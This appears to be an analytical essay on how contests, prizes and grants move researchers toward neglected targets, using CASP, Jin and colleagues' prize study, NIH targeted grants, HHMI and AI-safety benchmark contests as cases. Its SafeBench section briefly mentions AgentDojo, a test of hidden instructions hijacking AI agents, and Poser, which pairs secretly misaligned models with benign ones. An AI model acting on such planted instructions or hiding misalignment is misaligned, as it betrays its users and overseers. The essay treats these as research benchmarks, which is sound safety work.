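Progress on one part of the problem, contact prediction, stalled for especially long. Entrants in this category predict which amino acids end up next to each other although they are far apart in the chain. Evolution leaves clues, because when one of two touching amino acids changes, the other often changes too. From 2000 to 2014, only about 20 per cent of the contacts that entrants were most confident about were correct, even though the number of known sequences grew enormously. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, their report on the 2006 round, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) saw little sign of progress in contact prediction. They kept the category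 because some entrants were convinced that it would matter in the long run.

Those entrants were right. The older methods had found many false contacts because, if A touches B and B touches C, A and C also tend to change together even if they never touch. Better statistics dealt with this problem, and the accuracy of predicted contacts reached 47 per cent in 2016. In 2018, entrants used neural networks like those that had worked for image analysis, and accuracy rose to 70 per cent. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) attributes the jump in the accuracy of whole structures to this improved knowledge of contacts and distances. DeepMind had the best results in 2018, and in 2020 its AlphaFold2 system was about as accurate as experiments on two thirds of the targets.

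### Why entrants stayed, and what the contest contributed

The organisers' reports don't include teams' reasons for continuing to enter, so we have to infer them. One is that results in other parts of the contest were still improving. In 2006, most of the best predictions for proteins with known relatives were more accurate than the best result possible from copying the closest relative's structure, and automatic servers had nearly caught up with human teams. A group stuck on the hardest proteins could still do well on easier ones. Biologists also wanted the predictions, because they were finding new sequences much faster than they could determine structures. And since proteins fold reliably, entrants had good reason to think the problem had a solution.

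Accuracy in CASP rose quickly from a very low start in the first few rounds, and the number of groups rose with it. The contest is therefore good evidence that researchers will stay through a long period of little progress, but it doesn't show that a contest can attract them to a target on which the first attempts achieve nothing.

It is also hard to know how much of the progress would have happened without CASP, as Moult and colleagues acknowledged. They were more confident that the contest had shown which methods worked and where the field was stuck, and they thought it had reduced the number of misleading claims in print. General advances in neural networks account for much of the rest of the progress. But DeepMind's 2018 methods built directly on ideas from CASP's academic entrants, who had kept working on contacts through years of little progress, whereas the Winograd problems needed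 no such groundwork.

Contests can also reinforce the preference for quick success. Moult and colleagues acknowledged that CASP draws attention to results at the expense of methods. At the 2004 conference they set aside a day for promising methods that hadn't yet won anything, but they didn't repeat it. One entrant said he didn't come to CASP for "talks about things that don't work".

CASP's RNA category suggests that a contest can attract attention to a problem without producing much progress. The organisers added it in 2022 for RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. The category had the same organisers as the protein contest, similar rules and many entrants who already knew how to use neural networks. Yet in 2024, nearly all the predictions were poor when no related structure was available, and neural networks did no better than older methods, according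 to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. They think the main reason is a shortage of data. The public database of structures gained only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, far too few to close the gap with proteins. Two rounds is a short trial, but a contest evidently can't make up for missing data.

The organisers have since used the choice of categories to direct effort. The main aim of the latest round is to achieve breakthroughs in areas where neural networks have not yet produced them (CASP, 2026). One such area is immune complexes, in which an antibody attaches to its target. Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took first place for immune complexes and several other tasks (Mao and Yang, 2026). We can't tell from the ranking whether the new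 categories have produced a breakthrough, because it doesn't show how accurate the team's predictions were.

### Topics grow after a prize

Some prizes, like the ARC Prize, pay for progress on a stated problem. Most scientific prizes honour past work, but they also seem to attract people to the topics they recognise. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It links each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

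Jin and colleagues matched each of these topics with five others in the same discipline that had no connection with a prize but had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. The matching used six measures, including papers, citations, newcomers and the number of highly cited scientists. This makes it hard to attribute any difference after the prize to earlier growth.

Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40 per cent more papers than the matched topics and received 33 per cent more citations. They had 37 per cent more newcomers and 47 per cent more of the discipline's most-cited scientists, and they kept 55 per cent more of the people already working on them. Nearly half the newcomers were at the start of their careers. The gap began to open the year after the prize.

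Extra funding doesn't seem to explain why topics grow after a prize. Jin and colleagues looked at 2,853 topics with NIH funding and found that grants stayed level after the prize. Growth in citations was only 1.9 per cent higher when the prize came with money, but 14.6 per cent higher for each standard deviation in how recent the winner's work was. A committee that wants to attract people to a topic may do better to honour new work than to increase the prize money.

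Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused the growth. A committee of experts may notice that a topic is about to take off before paper counts show it, in which case the topic would have grown without the prize. Their definition of a prizewinning topic could also exaggerate the difference. The threshold of ten papers seems to include papers the winner wrote after the prize, and winners are more likely to keep publishing on a topic that is doing well. The pattern also holds only on average, and about 40 per cent of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

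Prizes for past work have a more basic limit when an evaluation target is hard, because a committee can honour a success only after somebody has had one. Such prizes may help a target where the first progress went largely unnoticed, but not one where nobody has made progress yet. More papers and citations also don't show that a topic has advanced, since many newcomers can publish a great deal without solving the original problem.

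### Two prizes for safety tests

One way round this limit is to reward people for finding failures. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 asked for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger, a sign that training may be teaching them something undesirable. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that each entrant submitted a dataset, an argument for its importance and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organisers offered up to $250,000 in prizes, with a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each.

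The contest had two rounds, and people who entered the first received reviewers' comments and results from other models. They could then improve their task and enter it again in the second. Adding a second round is an easy way to let people revise a weak first attempt.

Entrants submitted more than 80 tasks. Eleven won third prizes, and none won a first or second prize. Other researchers used the winning tasks almost at once. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested all eleven on larger models and found that on six of them, performance fell with size at first but then recovered. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on every task that had shown it, at least at the largest sizes. Waiting for larger models and better prompts would therefore have fixed many of these failures.

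*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) still cites the prize datasets as part of its motivation for new tasks on which models do worse when they spend longer reasoning. The prize seems to have given researchers both a set of tests and a question to pursue on newer systems, but we don't know how many of the entrants would have studied such failures without the prize.

SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety, offered prizes for new safety benchmarks in general. It opened in March 2024 with $250,000 from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the contest drew nearly 100 entries, and the judges awarded three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000.

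SafeBench may have rewarded good work more than it prompted new work. Some of the winners quickly found users, but Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, had them before it won. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used it to test leading models by the time the results came out. The rules in the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* also allowed teams to enter a paper they had already written, provided it came out after the contest opened. For example, the makers of AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, released it and presented it at a leading conference in 2024, then won $50,000 in 2025, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*.

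The contest also didn't clearly direct researchers to neglected targets. Three winners test attacks on models, which was already one of the most popular areas of safety research, and three more test whether models have skills useful for hacking or biology. Only one, Poser, is about deception. It consists of 324 pairs of models, one well behaved and the other secretly misaligned, and tests whether a method can distinguish them by examining their inner workings. The contest's results resemble those of exploratory grants in genetics, where applicants could choose any gene but mostly chose familiar ones. The judges also considered how easily a benchmark could be scored, which is sensible but puts the hardest targets at a disadvantage.

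SafeBench paid out about $2,500 per entry, and the contest on eliciting latent knowledge paid about $1,400. Neither amount would cover the cost of building a serious benchmark, so prizes of this size must work mainly through publicity, or by persuading people who were already interested to do the work.

Both contests also paid researchers to create tests rather than to improve results on them. Researchers already had good reasons to write benchmark papers. If the field lacks people willing to spend years raising the scores, another prize for new benchmarks won't do much to fix that.

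### What it costs to move a scientist

With targeted grants, the funder chooses the subject in advance. The NIH, for example, often invites applications on a particular disease, method or population. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) points out that funding agencies had long assumed scientists would adjust their research in response, without knowing how often they did or what it cost.

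Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this cost by looking at which scientists applied when the NIH offered such grants. Scientists can ignore a call for applications, so who applies shows how much money it takes to make up for an unfamiliar subject. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) summarises a version of the study in which moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a fairly small change of direction, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies that the usual amount was about $330,000 a year.

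A chart published by the American Economic Association shows that a grant's size affected whether scientists applied for it, but its similarity to their earlier work mattered much more.

Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost. However, the NIH didn't choose its topics at random, and the estimates come from established biomedical scientists with laboratories to re-equip. Moving from one AI benchmark to another may cost much less, since much of the equipment is software.

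If similarity matters this much, funders who want more work on honesty under pressure should get the most for their money by funding people who already do similar work, such as detecting information that a model has learned but that doesn't appear in its answers. Beginners are also a good choice because they have no established line of research to give up. This may be why so many newcomers to prizewinning topics in Jin and colleagues' study were early in their careers.

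### Grants that allow for early failure

Redirecting researchers to a hard target is of little use if the funder ends the project at its next review. Suppose a project on a hard target has a 10 per cent chance each year of producing its first publishable result. After two years, 19 per cent of such projects will have one, and after five years, 41 per cent will. A funder who stops every project without a result at two years will stop 81 out of 100, including 22 that would have produced one by the end of the fifth year.

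The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, funds scientists for long periods and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles, require applicants to say in advance what they will deliver, and are harder to renew after a failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) used this difference to study how funding terms affect research.

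Researchers tracked the work of 73 life scientists, whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009). They compared these scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had similar achievements, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. They compared how each group's work changed over time so that initial differences between the groups wouldn't count.

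The HHMI scientists went on to produce high-impact papers at a much higher rate. They also moved towards newer lines of research, as we would expect if short reviews had been holding them back. Azoulay said that funders should reward "future performance, not performance today".

However, HHMI chose its scientists carefully, and its committees may have recognised promise that didn't appear in publication records. An appointment also brings prestige and plenty of money. Azoulay and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of patience from these other advantages. Even if patience explains the whole effect, HHMI lets its scientists choose their own subjects, so patience would encourage exploration in general and not work on any particular target. A funder could combine a long funding term with a named target, but neither Azoulay's study nor Myers's tested that combination.

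*Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2022) looks to the behaviour of applicants, review panels and agencies to explain why there isn't more patient funding. It opens with the trouble that pioneers of mRNA drugs had in getting support for research that later made the best-known COVID-19 vaccines possible. The example is striking, but it was chosen with hindsight, and the panels that turned down those pioneers also turned down many ideas that would have failed.

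AI safety has also attracted targeted funding. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million, and Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million. Much of the work they funded is probably still in progress. Counting the resulting papers won't be enough to judge these programs, because some of the recipients would have worked on the same subjects anyway. It would be better to compare recipients with applicants who narrowly missed a grant.

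### Letting AI systems try neglected problems

A much cheaper approach is to have an AI system attempt problems in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI reported progress on 372 of about 4,000 mathematics problems that it had given to one model, or roughly 9 per cent. A mathematician who failed on nine problems out of ten might not get another job, but a model's failed attempts use only computing time. Researchers can also give a model problems that aren't popular. Open problems aren't necessarily neglected, but a list of 4,000 is bound to contain many that few people had worked on seriously.

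This interrupts the chain at its first step, as long as somebody can tell which attempts succeeded. That is unusually easy in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. Suppose a judge accepted every real success but also one in ten failures. Out of 4,000 attempts with 372 successes, the judge would accept 735, and almost half of those would be wrong. Checking has to be more accurate when successes are rarer, and they are rarest on the hardest problems.

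Many safety targets lack such a check. A model that generated thousands of ideas for making other models honest would mostly create work for human experts, who would have to assess them, as METR's researchers did with model-designed evaluations. Using an unreliable score instead would run into Goodhart's law.

Researchers can loosen this limit by building checks. For example, they could plant a secret in a model and have an AI system try thousands of methods for extracting it. AI systems could also rerun old benchmarks that have only one or two published results, to see whether newer methods do better. The reruns would give a new estimate of how tractable those targets are, regardless of how many people had worked on them. Their importance would still have to be judged separately.

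### How the instruments compare

Myers's study of targeted grants is the best evidence on whether researchers can be drawn to a chosen topic. It examines how scientists responded when a funder offered money for work on a specific subject, and estimates how much money it takes to get them to switch. The study of prizes by Jin and colleagues is much larger, but the prize committees chose topics that had already succeeded, so it is harder to tell what effect the prizes had. CASP is weaker evidence still because it is a single case without a comparison group, though it lasted long enough to show that people kept taking part despite failure. SafeBench and the Inverse Scaling Prize provide the weakest evidence, because the number of entries doesn't show what the entrants would otherwise have done.

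The order changes if we ask which instrument produces progress. Azoulay and colleagues have the strongest study of human researchers because they compared similar scientists under different terms, although they measured progress by highly cited papers. CASP measured progress far more directly, against laboratory results, but we can't tell from it how much of that progress the contest caused. OpenAI's result is also direct, because the problems were open until the model made progress on them. The only doubt is how soon people would have done the same. We can learn little from this result about targets without a reliable check.

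Funders could get better evidence fairly cheaply. A funder with ten neglected targets of similar merit and money for five could choose the five by lottery. Five years later, it could compare the funded and unfunded targets by counting the people who had started work on each and, separately, measuring how far the best scores had risen on tests it had fixed in advance.
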